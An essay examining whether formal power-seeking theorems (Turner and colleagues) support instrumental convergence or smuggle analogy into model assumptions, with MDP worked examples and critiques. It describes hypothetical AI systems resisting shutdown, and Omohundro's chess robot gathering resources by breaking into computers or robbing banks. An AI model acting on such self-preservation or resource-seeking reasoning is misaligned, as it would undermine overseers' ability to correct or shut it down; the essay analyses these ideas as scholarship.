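# Do power-seeking theorems remove the analogy with familiar agents or move it into the model?

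## Why a theorem was wanted, and what it would take to remove an analogy

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, such as survival and resources, serve a wide range of final goals, so agents with different goals may pursue the same things. Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence rely heavily on this thesis. If it holds for AI systems, a system could come to resist shutdown or gather resources even though nobody gave it a wish to survive or rule. Critics reply that proponents of the thesis are projecting human motives onto machines. Several researchers have since proved that, in certain formal environments, most goals make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. How strongly such a proof supports the thesis depends on whether it removes the comparison with people and animals or moves it into the assumptions.

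### Two versions of the thesis

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His standard illustration is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gives the robot a utility function (a number for each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent ranks higher) that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so futures in which someone pulls the plug score very low, and a system that maximizes expected utility will adopt the subgoal of preventing them. More computing power would also raise the expected number of wins, as would money for chess books and tutors, so the robot acquires the subgoal of getting both, by breaking into computers or robbing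 banks if nothing in its utility function counts against that.

Much of this depends on the robot maximizing expected utility. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, draws on economics to explain why it would. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove such flaws, and he argues that the limit of this process is a rational economic agent.

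Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the thesis in terms of reasons. Attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. An agent whose goal lies in the future can often do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own existence. Bostrom adds that software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, and that an agent without easy ways to gather and use resources may find that more of them are not worth the effort.

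Omohundro and Bostrom both knew the charge of anthropomorphism but handled it differently. Omohundro derived his drives from utility maximization but still described them as resembling human or animal drives, and he compared the finished chess robot to a "paranoid human sociopath". Bostrom opened his paper with a section on avoiding anthropomorphism, in which he imagined an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that people don't normally speak of a drive to file a tax return, even though filing one is a convergent means of staying out of trouble.

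### The objection

The best-known statement of the objection is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by AI researcher Yann LeCun and neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argue that people conflate intelligence with a drive for dominance because the two went together in the history of violent primates. Natural selection gave animals survival instincts, but AI systems never went through it, so they had no need to evolve such an instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. LeCun and Zador add that the link is loose even among intelligent animals, since female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies.

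This argument is strong against the villains of science fiction but much weaker against the chess robot, which has no survival instinct either. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced his case to the claim that if an agent's goal is to play good chess, and it plays no chess while switched off, then it should try to stay on. He already assumes that intelligence can serve any goal. To answer him, LeCun and Zador would have to show that staying on is not useful for most goals, or that real systems do not act on that usefulness, and their point about natural selection shows neither.

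Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, raises a worry about vocabulary that is harder to dismiss. She revives the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 complaint about "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a routine "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" assumes what he ought to demonstrate. McDermott suggested renaming the routine "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding. Mitchell finds the same habit decades later, for instance when Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, speaks of the "goal" of the Go program AlphaGo. She allows that one can defend such talk as shorthand, but says it can still shape how even experts think their systems resemble human intelligence.

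This matters for the chess robot because the argument begins by assuming it has a goal. An ordinary chess program searches over board positions and moves, and that search includes neither the robot's plug nor the person reaching to unplug it. Omohundro's reasoning concerns a machine that represents its own continued running as something its actions can affect. Whether a given program does this depends on how it is built, and we can't settle it by saying that the program has a "goal".

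### What Turner and colleagues set out to show

The informal thesis also leaves open how wide a "wide range" of goals is and how to count them. A reader can easily fill the gap by imagining what a person would do in the machine's place. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026), a critic of the whole line of argument, sees the theorems as a response to the informal arguments' failure to persuade.

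*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the central attempt. A later version lists LeCun and Zador's essay and Mitchell's paper among the sources of the suspicion that concerns about power-seeking come from anthropomorphizing AI systems. Turner and colleagues reply that the tendency to seek power comes instead from symmetries in the structure of many formal environments. Roughly, if one choice leads to the same options as another under different labels, plus some extra ones, most goals favour the choice with more options. They add that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

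### A robot with three states

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice with states, actions, and probabilities of moving from one state to another given an action. For example, a delivery robot might have three states called Dock, Road and Off. At Dock it can wait, drive out to Road, or power down to Off. On Road it can keep driving or return to Dock. At Off, every action leads back to Off, so Off is a *terminal state*, one the agent can never leave. Modellers often use a terminal state to represent shutdown or death. In this example, every move succeeds with probability 1.

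A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, and in the theorems it stands for a goal. Let Road have reward 1, Off 0.5 and Dock 0. The *discount rate*, written γ, is the factor between 0 and 1 by which reward one step later counts for less. At γ = 0.9, a robot that starts at Dock, drives out and stays out collects

0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.

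Powering down yields half of that, 4.5, and waiting at Dock forever yields nothing. An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats in total expected reward for a given reward function. Here, the optimal policy is to go out on the road, so the robot avoids shutdown even though the calculation doesn't include any fear of it.

The same three rewards can be assigned differently, with 1 for Off, 0.5 for Road and 0 for Dock. A robot that starts on Road and stays there gets a total of 0.5/(1 − γ). If it goes home to shut down, it gets 0.5 + γ²/(1 − γ), because it must first pass through Dock, where the reward is 0. Shutting down is better whenever γ is above 0.5. A patient robot with γ = 0.9 gets 8.6 by shutting down and only 5 by staying on Road, while an impatient one with γ = 0.3 gets about 0.63 by shutting down and 0.71 by staying on Road.

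So an MDP has no built-in preference for survival. A tendency towards survival can only come from how its states connect, together with some way of counting goals, and the theorem is about these two things.

### Analogy, deduction and fit

Someone who claims that a real delivery robot will avoid being switched off might argue by analogy that animals that pursue aims protect their lives, so the robot, which also pursues an aim, will try to keep running. The philosopher Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), sorted the features of two things being compared into a positive analogy (features they share), a negative analogy (features on which they differ) and a neutral analogy (features not yet known to be either). To argue by analogy is to predict that a neutral feature will turn out to be shared. Paul Bartha, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), also requires the arguer to say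 what connects the features in the familiar case and to give some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new one.

The two sides answer Bartha's demand differently. LeCun and Zador hold that natural selection produces the connection in animals, and the robot has no such history. Omohundro can point to a second connection, means-end reasoning. A person who wants to finish writing a book has a reason to look before crossing the street, apart from any instinct. That seems right about people, but applying it to the robot requires evidence that the robot selects its actions in some comparable way.

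The calculation with Dock, Road and Off is a deduction inside a model, so anyone who accepts the states, the transitions and the numbers has to accept the result. It also passes McDermott's renaming. If we call the states 1, 2 and 3 and the reward function a list of numbers, every step is still valid, so no step depends on a likeness to people. But the renamed calculation is also no longer about robots or shutdown.

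Applying the theorem to the delivery robot requires a claim of fit, which links the model to its *target system*, the real agent and surroundings that the modeller wants to represent. Roman Frigg and Stephan Hartmann's encyclopedia article *Models in Science* distinguishes learning about a model from turning that knowledge into knowledge of the target. For the robot, the second step requires that its situation divides into these three states for the purposes at hand, that nothing leads out of Off, and that its controller picks actions roughly as an optimal policy would for some reward function. Logs or source code might support those claims, or the only support might be a vague sense that the robot is like a courier who wants to stay alive. The proof is valid in either case, so a theorem can remove analogy from the reasoning and still leave it in the premises.

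### The test

Whether a theorem removes the analogy therefore depends on what supports each of its assumptions for the target system. An assumption supported by measurements of that system or facts about its design doesn't rely on the analogy, but one supported only by the system's likeness to people, animals or game characters moves the analogy into the model.

An engineer can read in the delivery robot's control software that it has three commands at Dock, without comparing the robot to anything else. But the modeller may have made Off inescapable because being switched off resembles death, which is permanent. In fact, staff switch the robot on again every morning. If we add a transition from Off back to Dock and keep the first reward function and γ = 0.9, a robot that powers down once, restarts and then drives out collects 7.74. The loss from a single shutdown drops from 4.5 to 1.26, so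 most of the incentive to avoid shutdown came from the assumption that Off is permanent.

An analogy that has been moved into the model can still be true. Some shutdowns are final, and people are sometimes a good guide to other agents. But an argument that rests on such an analogy is no stronger than the resemblance it assumes, even if every later step is rigorous.

Some assumptions fit neither description because they are explicit enough to test, but nobody has yet tested them for the system in question. Suppose the modeller assumes that the robot's trained controller acts nearly optimally for its reward function. Engineers could check this by training controllers on many different rewards and comparing each one's behaviour with the optimum. Stating the assumption improves on the informal argument, since a critic now knows what to measure, but it is not evidence that the assumption holds.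 Turner and colleagues made an assumption of this sort about their own results. Their main theorems cover only optimal policies in finite MDPs, and they acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. They still expected the key conclusions to generalize, because the field of reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, aims to bring learned policies closer to optimality.

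## What the theorem proves, step by step

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner et al., NeurIPS 2021) contains several versions of the idea that most goals favour the choice with more options. The main difficulty is defining "options" and "most" exactly, after which the proof is short.

### Futures as lists of visits

The running example is a small environment in which an agent can go left, go right or shut down for good. Left and right lead into separate rooms that the agent can't leave. Beyond its entrance, each room has two spots, A and B in the left room and C and D in the right. The agent can stay at A indefinitely or move to B, but from B it must go straight back to A. In the right room, it can stay at C or D indefinitely or move between them.

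To describe what an agent can do from a given state, Turner and colleagues use the *visit distribution* of a policy. This is a list of how often the policy brings the agent to each state, where a visit t steps from now counts as γᵗ of a visit. For a policy π that starts in state s,

f(π, s) = e(s₀) + γ e(s₁) + γ² e(s₂) + …

Here s₀ is s, and e(sₜ) is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at time t and a 0 for every other state. If moves can misfire, expected visits replace actual ones. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. F(s) stands for the set of all visit distributions available from s. At γ = 0.9, F(A) has two members and F(C) has three:

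| Start | What the agent does | Discounted visits |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stays at A | A: 10 |
| A | Alternates between A and B | A: 5.26, B: 4.74 |
| C | Stays at C | C: 10 |
| C | Alternates between C and D | C: 5.26, D: 4.74 |
| C | Moves to D and stays there | C: 1, D: 9 |

We get a policy's total reward by multiplying each entry by the reward of that state and adding up the results. The delivery robot that left Dock and stayed out made 1 visit to Dock and 9 discounted visits to Road, so with a reward of 0 at Dock and 1 at Road, it collected 9. Because the visits depend only on the environment and the policy, and the rewards only on the goal, we can hold the environment fixed and ask what happens as the goal varies.

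Some of these futures are never the only best choice, whatever the reward function. Alternating between C and D is one, because the agent can always do at least as well by staying in whichever state has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such a visit distribution *dominated*, and they can leave it out of their theorems. Alternating between A and B is not dominated, because the agent can't stay at B. If B is the only state with any reward, alternating is the best it can do.

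### POWER as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues start from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a single reward function R, they measure how well an agent can do from state s by V*(s, γ), the total reward of an optimal policy that starts there. They then average this over a probability distribution of reward functions. The plain average includes the reward of the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer influence. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. So they subtract the present reward and rescale:

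POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from the distribution.

Suppose the states' rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state, the agent collects the same reward R(s) forever, so V*(s, γ) − R(s) equals γR(s)/(1 − γ). Rescaling by (1 − γ)/γ leaves R(s), which averages 1/2, so the POWER of the shutdown state is 1/2.

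From C, the agent can spend every later step at C or every later step at D, so the rescaled quantity is the larger of two rewards. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so C's POWER is 2/3 at every discount rate. A's POWER falls in between, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ = 0.9. When B's reward is higher than A's, the agent can collect it only every other step.

An agent that can settle in any of n states from the next step onward has POWER n/(n + 1) under this distribution. A third option raises POWER from 2/3 to 3/4, while the hundredth adds only about 0.0001. The delivery robot at Dock can wait, stay out on the road or power down, so its POWER is 3/4 at Dock, compared with 1/2 at Off. Turner and colleagues also prove that if an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ under this distribution.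 At γ = 0.9, the POWER of Dock and Road therefore differs by at most 0.1.

All of these numbers depend on the distribution. If it contains only the reward function that assigns 1 to being shut down and 0 to everything else, the shutdown state has POWER 1 and C has POWER 0. To claim that C gives the agent more power than shutdown does, Turner and colleagues needed a comparison that doesn't rest on one favourable distribution.

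### Shuffling the rewards

The proof works by comparing each reward function with shuffled versions of itself. A *permutation* φ reassigns the states one-to-one, and the permuted reward function φ·R gives state φ(s) the reward that R gives s. The *orbit* of R is the set of all reward functions that permutations of R can produce. The example has eight states: the start, the shutdown state, two entrances and the four spots. A reward function that assigns a different reward to each state therefore has an orbit of 40,320 members, while one that assigns 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest has an orbit of only eight.

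A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, because we can shuffle all its reward functions in the same way. Shuffling doesn't change the uniform distribution, so its orbit has one member.

Now let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the reward function or distribution, such as the POWER of C and the POWER of A. Turner and colleagues write f₁ ≥most f₂ when, in every orbit,

(number of members with f₁ > f₂) ≥ (number of members with f₁ < f₂).

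This is weaker than "most" in everyday English, because ties count for neither side and an even split satisfies the condition. It does imply that f₁ is at least as large as f₂ on at least half of every orbit. But the condition is still demanding, because it must hold for every orbit, whatever reward values we start with.

Last, one set of visit distributions *contains a copy* of another if a permutation that swaps some states in pairs and leaves the rest alone turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. In the example, swapping A with C and B with D turns staying at A into staying at C, and alternating between A and B into alternating between C and D. Both results belong to F(C), so F(C) contains a copy of F(A). F(C) also contains the option of moving to D and staying there.

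### The pairing argument

Proposition 6.6 covers states with more options:

If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

F(s) only needs to contain a copy of the undominated members of F(s′). If s also offers an undominated option outside the copy, the reverse relation fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, so in at least one orbit, the members that give s the greater POWER outnumber those that give it to s′. This can't hold for every orbit, because a reward function that assigns the same reward to every state produces only ties.

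To see why the proposition holds, suppose some reward function R favours the smaller set of options. Write small(R) for the best value available from the smaller set and large(R) for the best available from the larger one. Let φ be the swap that turns the smaller set into its copy. Then

small(φ·R) ≤ large(R) < small(R) ≤ large(φ·R).

The middle inequality is the assumption that R favours the smaller set. The right-hand inequality holds because shuffling the rewards along with the states changes no totals. The agent can collect as much from the copy under φ·R as it could from the smaller set under R, and the larger set contains that copy. The left-hand inequality follows in the same way with R and φ·R exchanged, since doing a swap twice restores the original. Comparing the ends of the chain shows that φ·R favours the larger set.

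So every reward function that favours the smaller set has a partner that favours the larger one. Different reward functions have different partners, so those that favour the smaller set can't be in the majority. The same argument works for distributions of reward functions.

For example, let the rewards be 4 at A, 0 at B, 1 at C and 3 at D, with γ = 0.9. An agent starting from A can collect 40 by staying there, but from C it can collect at most 28, by moving to D and staying there. After the swap, the rewards are 1 at A, 3 at B, 4 at C and 0 at D. The most the agent can collect is now 19.5 from A and 40 from C.

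The swap doesn't always turn a case where C is better into one where A is better. With rewards of 0 at A, 4 at B, 1 at C and 3 at D, the best totals are 18.9 from A and 28 from C. After the swap, they are 19.5 and 36. C is better both times because the agent can settle at D but not at B. Because of pairs like this, C is better than A in 16 of the 24 ways to assign the rewards 0, 1, 3 and 4 to the four spots, and A is better in only 8.

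The argument requires only lists of numbers and a swap that maps one set of lists into another. Turner and colleagues are therefore right that, inside the model, the tendency comes from symmetry.

The proposition compares only two states at a time. It shows that the shutdown state has no more POWER than A for most distributions, and that A has no more than C for most distributions. Turner and colleagues point out that it doesn't follow that most distributions rank all three in that order, because the two comparisons may hold for different members of the orbit.

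### From states to actions

POWER is a property of states, so predicting behaviour requires a further result about actions. The *optimality probability* of an action is the probability that a reward function drawn from the distribution has an optimal policy that takes this action. For a single reward function, this probability is 1 or 0.

Proposition 6.9 concerns two actions, a and a′, that are available in the same state s. Suppose the visit distributions that begin with a contain a copy of those that begin with a′. If the agent can never return to s after taking a′, then

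E[POWER after a] ≥most E[POWER after a′]

where E allows for chance in where the action leads. If, in addition, the agent can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions at s (or an action with identical effects), then for every discount rate

P(a is optimal) ≥most P(a′ is optimal).

The condition on returning to s applies only to the claim about POWER, and the condition on other routes only to the claim about optimality. Both conditions hold for going right and going left in the example, so going right tends to lead to more POWER and tends to be optimal. Turner and colleagues also apply the proposition informally to a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would reduce the robot's options, which suggests that optimal policies tend not to break it right away.

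The proposition does not rank going left above shutting down at every discount rate, although Thorstad summarizes the example as if it covered this comparison too. An agent that shuts down spends every later step in the same state, while an agent that goes left must first pass through the entrance, so the futures on the left contain no exact copy of the shutdown future.

The gap matters for a reward function that gives −1 in one state and 0 everywhere else. Its orbit has eight members, one for each state where the penalty can go. Going left beats shutting down only when the penalty is on the shutdown state. Shutting down beats going left when the penalty is on the left entrance or on A, which an agent in the left room can't avoid. Shutting down is therefore better for two members and going left for only one, so the ranking fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

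### The long run and shutdown

The paper's main theorem deals with this by covering only the long run. As γ approaches 1, the reward from a few early steps counts for less and less, and an optimal policy is one with the highest average reward per step, which Turner and colleagues call *average-optimal*.

If we multiply a visit distribution by 1 − γ and let γ approach 1, we get a *recurrent state distribution*, the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. From the start of the example, the agent can end up spending all its time at A, C, D or in the shutdown state. It can also split its time equally between A and B or between C and D. In all of these distributions, the share of time spent at the entrances is zero.

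Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run outcomes, which we can call X and X′:

If X contains a copy of X′, then P(X is average-optimal) ≥most P(X′ is average-optimal).

Here P(X is average-optimal) is the probability that some average-optimal policy leads to an outcome in X. The theorem also requires that the undominated outcomes outside X and X′ share no states with the outcomes inside them. If X has an undominated outcome outside the copy, the reverse relation fails.

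Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state x in which the agent can stay forever. If there is at least one other such state that the agent can reach and stay in, then

P(ending up somewhere other than x is average-optimal) ≥most P(ending up at x is average-optimal).

If there is a third such state, the reverse relation fails. In the example, when x is the shutdown state, A, C and D are all available alternatives, so both parts of the corollary hold.

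The corollary is about where a policy ends up, not which states it passes through, so it doesn't rule out a robot idling in the middle of a room for a while and then moving on. But an agent can't leave a terminal state, so a policy that ends up elsewhere must never enter it. Turner and colleagues use this to get from the corollary to the claim that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. The only property of shutdown they use is that it can't be undone.

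The corollary covers only the limiting case of average reward. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so if one action leads to strictly more POWER than another in the limit, it also does so at discount rates close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work.

### Counting Pac-Man's outcomes

The paper's best-known illustration is the video game Pac-Man, in which a player moves through a maze while avoiding ghosts. Turner and colleagues keep the rules of movement but replace the usual score with a reward function that varies. In the position they consider, going left runs the player into a ghost and ends in a "game over" state, while other directions leave thousands of long-run outcomes reachable. So average-optimal policies tend not to go left, even though most reward functions look nothing like the game's score.

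Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, reduce the game to three final outcomes, so that we can check the count by hand. Pac-Man either dies to the ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. Start with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and shuffle them in every possible way:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
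| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

Four of the six permutations favour survival. Each row in which the ghost is best has two partners, which we get by swapping the ghost's 10 with the cherry's utility or the apple's. These swaps turn the first row into the second and third, and the fourth row into the fifth and sixth.

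Survival therefore wins by two to one, whereas the pairing argument in the 2021 paper guarantees only that it doesn't lose. Turner and colleagues had asked whether more of these swaps guarantee a larger majority, and Turner and Tadepalli prove that they do. If n permutations turn each case that favours the smaller set into n cases that favour the larger one, with no overlaps, then the larger set wins by at least n to one. Their proof covers many decision procedures besides maximizing reward, provided that permuting a procedure's parameters can redirect its choice.

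The delivery robot's table has the same form, with Off in place of the ghost and Dock and Road in place of the fruit, so a robot that maximizes average reward avoids Off under four of the six permutations. With 1,000 permanent alternatives to death and a different utility for every outcome, death would be best in only 1 of every 1,001 permutations. The size of the majority therefore depends on how many outcomes the modeller treats as different.

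### What the results leave open

The table doesn't show which of the six rows describes a particular Pac-Man. If it is the first row, the optimal policy is to run into the ghost. In Thorstad's similar example for the environment with two rooms, shutdown has a reward of 3, A and B have 2, C and D have 1, and the remaining states have 0. An agent with these rewards does best by shutting down immediately, even though most permutations of them favour something else. Turner and colleagues write that their results apply to individual reward functions, but in each case they prove something about the function's whole orbit.

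The count gives every member of an orbit the same weight, so it is not the probability that a real system will avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members may be more likely than others in practice. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to specify one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

The results are also about optimal policies, and training need not produce one. As Turner and Tadepalli point out, it need not even produce a policy that aims to maximize the reward it was trained on. Turner later saw this as a serious problem with his early presentation of the theory. In May 2023 he added a note to his blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that the post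 gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

Finally, the theorems concern the agent's own options and don't show that the agent will take anything from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad objects that they offer no extended argument for this conjecture. Turner and colleagues do say that they don't yet formally understand whether or when POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others, and that they "make no claims about when large-scale AI power-seeking behavior could become plausible".

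## Choosing the states: which differences count as different outcomes

The pairing argument compares sets of outcomes, so its conclusion depends on which differences in the world the modeller counts as different outcomes. This choice is called a *state abstraction*. The delivery robot's model has a single Off state. The modeller could also have recorded which of eight storage lockers the robot powers down in, which would give eight Off states. The robot and the building are the same in both models, but staying on is better for most goals if there is one Off state, and powering down is better for most goals if there are eight.

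### How the count moves

Suppose a patient robot can settle into either of two lasting outcomes if it stays on, Dock or Road, and into any of k lasting outcomes if it powers down. Draw a utility for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each of the 2 + k outcomes is equally likely to have the highest utility, so

P(staying on is best) = 2/(2 + k).

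| Distinguishable Off outcomes (k) | Probability that staying on is best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 8 | 20% |

With k = 1, this is the same count as in the Pac-Man example, where survival was optimal under four of six permutations. Giving every outcome the same chance applies the principle of indifference, which is open to dispute, but even someone who accepts it has to choose k. The theorems of Turner and colleagues hold for every k. With eight Off states, the shutdown outcomes contain a copy of the survival outcomes, so Theorem 6.13 implies that shutting down tends to be optimal.

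If the modeller merges Dock and Road into a single state called On, each side has one outcome and the majority disappears. A commenter on one of Turner's posts merged the states of Pac-Man in the same way, leaving one for the start, one for the ghost and one for living happily ever after.

The extra Off states have this much effect only if the robot can choose among them. If staff instead put the powered-down robot in a random locker, powering down is worth the average of eight utilities, which is rarely very high. With utilities uniform between 0 and 1, staying on is then best about 74% of the time, more than with a single Off state. A new distinction can also leave the probability unchanged if it applies both to staying on and to powering down. For example, if the robot can leave a parcel at any of three addresses before it does either, recording the address turns two On outcomes and one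 Off outcome into six and three, and the probability that staying on is best remains 67%.

How many ways of being off or on count as different outcomes depends on which ones the agent can bring about and which ones its goals might rank differently, so it isn't enough to say that there are many ways to be either.

### Dreamland

Thorstad bases an objection on this sensitivity. He replaces the shutdown state in the two-room environment with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two Dreamland states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. Each state represents a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

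If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Three Dreamland states are enough if the agent can also stay where it is, because we can swap one with a room's entrance and the other two with that room's spots. By Proposition 6.9, entering Dreamland then ranks above going left and above going right at every discount rate.

A goal that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to all others shows the effect. In the original environment, one placement of the 1 favours shutdown in the long run and four favour a room. If Dreamland has 100 states, 100 placements favour Dreamland and four still favour a room.

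Thorstad sees a problem with both available replies. Turner and colleagues could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there. But developers could then remove the danger by teaching their agents about Dreamland, so the theorems would not have identified a threat that is hard to fix. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see through the ruse and value all of Dreamland's states about equally. Thorstad is very sympathetic to this reply, but he points out that it abandons the counting argument. If an agent treats a hundred ways of counting sheep much like one shutdown state, we can't infer much about its behaviour from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

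It is hard to believe that real agents would mostly choose Dreamland. Few people would expect a trading program to give up trading because it had found a hundred ways to count sheep, presumably because they don't think its goals depend on which sheep it counts. But conceding this weakens the defenders' argument less than Thorstad suggests. If all Dreamland states have the same utility, they count as one outcome, and with two outcomes outside Dreamland, staying out is again best 67% of the time. The defenders can therefore keep their conclusion if they can show that an agent's goals distinguish more finely among the outcomes outside Dreamland than among those inside it.

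The defenders would have to treat survival the same way, though. Many of Pac-Man's thousands of long-run outcomes might differ only in which corner of the maze he circles, and an agent might care about that as little as it cares about sheep. In either case, the defenders now need a premise about what agents value, and the symmetry argument was attractive because it seemed not to need one.

### Unrolling the states

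Dreamland gives the agent new places to go. In *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Turner quotes a forum user called Ofer, who got a similar effect by changing only the description. In Ofer's example, a student records every action in a blog that no one reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state. Two courses of action that leave the rest of the world identical now lead to different states, because the blog posts differ. Paths that used to meet now stay separate, so the graph of states "unrolls" into a tree with the same number of branches at every point. Ofer argued that if rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, all the states then have the same POWER.

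As a small example, suppose the robot in a room with a vase first either breaks the vase or keeps it, then makes two more choices between two actions each. Those two choices lead to four different final arrangements of the room if the vase is intact, but always to the same shards on the floor if it is broken. Keeping the vase therefore leads to four of the five possible outcomes, so it is best for 4/5 of goals under the same independent draws.

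If the state also includes a full log of the robot's actions, the four action sequences that can follow breaking the vase count as four different outcomes, even though they all leave the room the same. Breaking the vase and sparing it then lead to four outcomes each, so there is no tendency to spare the vase.

Turner accepted that a modeller can do this and that most goals over the unrolled states favour no particular action. He also pointed out that the original goals still favour the same actions when we translate them into the new model. A goal that ignores the log gives all four broken-vase outcomes the same utility, so among such goals the vase still survives 4/5 of the time. The log adds a huge number of new goals that depend on the record itself. Ofer found it implausible that instrumental convergence could stop applying because of a log that makes up a tiny part of the world, and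 proposed giving simpler goals more weight. Turner replied that the log's structure matters, not its size, because a log of every action makes it easy to write a reward function for any sequence of actions.

Ofer made an exception for environments in which the agent can lose its ability to influence anything. If powering down ends the robot's actions, it also ends the log. Suppose a robot that stays on has two more binary choices. It can produce four logs, while a robot that powers down can produce only one, so staying on is best for 4/5 of goals. The share was 2/3 without a log, so unrolling can strengthen the case for avoiding shutdown.

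However, the exception depends on what shutdown does. Turner objected that Ofer's log would have to keep recording the agent's choices even after an explosion had destroyed the agent, which an ordinary security camera could not do. Ofer then suggested a robot shut in a box, where it can still move its arms but can't affect anything outside. For everyone else the robot is effectively shut down, but a log of its movements keeps branching, so the count returns to four against four.

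### Goals about actions and goals about results

Turner later worked through a similar contrast in a different environment. An agent looks at a picture through a webcam and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 on its first move, it "dies", in the sense that nothing it does afterwards changes what it sees. With four pixels and ten further steps, the outcomes are as follows:

| What the goal can depend on | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving |
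|---|---|---|
| The final picture and whether the agent is alive | 1 | At most 16 |
| Every picture the agent sees | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| Every picture and every action | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The environment is the same in each row, but the majority for survival grows from at most 16:1 to more than 1,000,000:1, and then disappears. Turner concluded that instrumental convergence does not exist for goals over full histories of actions and observations without further assumptions about those goals. An optimal agent with a randomly chosen goal of this kind would behave unpredictably.

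This is a substantial concession, although Turner did not think it removed the danger. He expected to see instrumental convergence in practice because the goals people want to give an agent are highly structured and rarely arbitrary preferences over action logs. That seems right for a delivery company, which wants parcels in the right places and doesn't care about the sequence of motor commands. But this is an observation about customers and designers, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

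### Does the agent's interface settle the matter?

In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner answers the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that the modeller doesn't get to choose the states. The argument starts from how engineers train a policy. The policy takes in an observation and outputs an action, so the engineers must decide how to encode both. The observations might be camera images or Pac-Man screens, and the actions might be numbers sent to a motor. If what the agent sees next depends only on its current observation and action, those encodings and the task's dynamics fix the MDP.

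Turner applies this to someone who claims that Pac-Man's death by the red ghost is "5 googolplex" different terminal states. The claim implies that the agent's encoding can distinguish all of those states and that someone could write reward functions that treat them differently. If so, Turner says, optimal policies would tend to run into the ghost. But the claim is false, as anyone who knows the encoding can check.

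This works well for Pac-Man because facts about the program support the state abstraction, so it does not depend on a resemblance between Pac-Man and an animal. In Turner's version, the game-over screen shows the final configuration, so a Pac-Man who escapes this ghost can still reach many other game-over screens. Those later deaths count among the outcomes in favour of escaping. The count therefore supports avoiding this death now, but showing that Pac-Man tends to avoid death altogether would require a further argument.

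The commenter who had merged Pac-Man's states replied that Turner had only moved the subjectivity into the choice of interface. Turner answered that he was not claiming there is one correct architecture. To predict what a system will do, we first need to know, or estimate, which architecture its builders will use. Their choice becomes a fact about the world once they make it, but it is still a choice. *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (Hutter, 2008) describes extracting a good state representation from raw observations as "an art performed by human designers". Anyone forecasting what an unbuilt system will do has to guess how its designers will represent its states.

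The interface also determines only which differences the agent can detect. Counting them as separate outcomes in the theorem requires assuming that goals may rank each outcome independently. A camera might give the delivery robot a million distinguishable images of the same loading bay, but that doesn't imply that the robot's goals rank each image separately.

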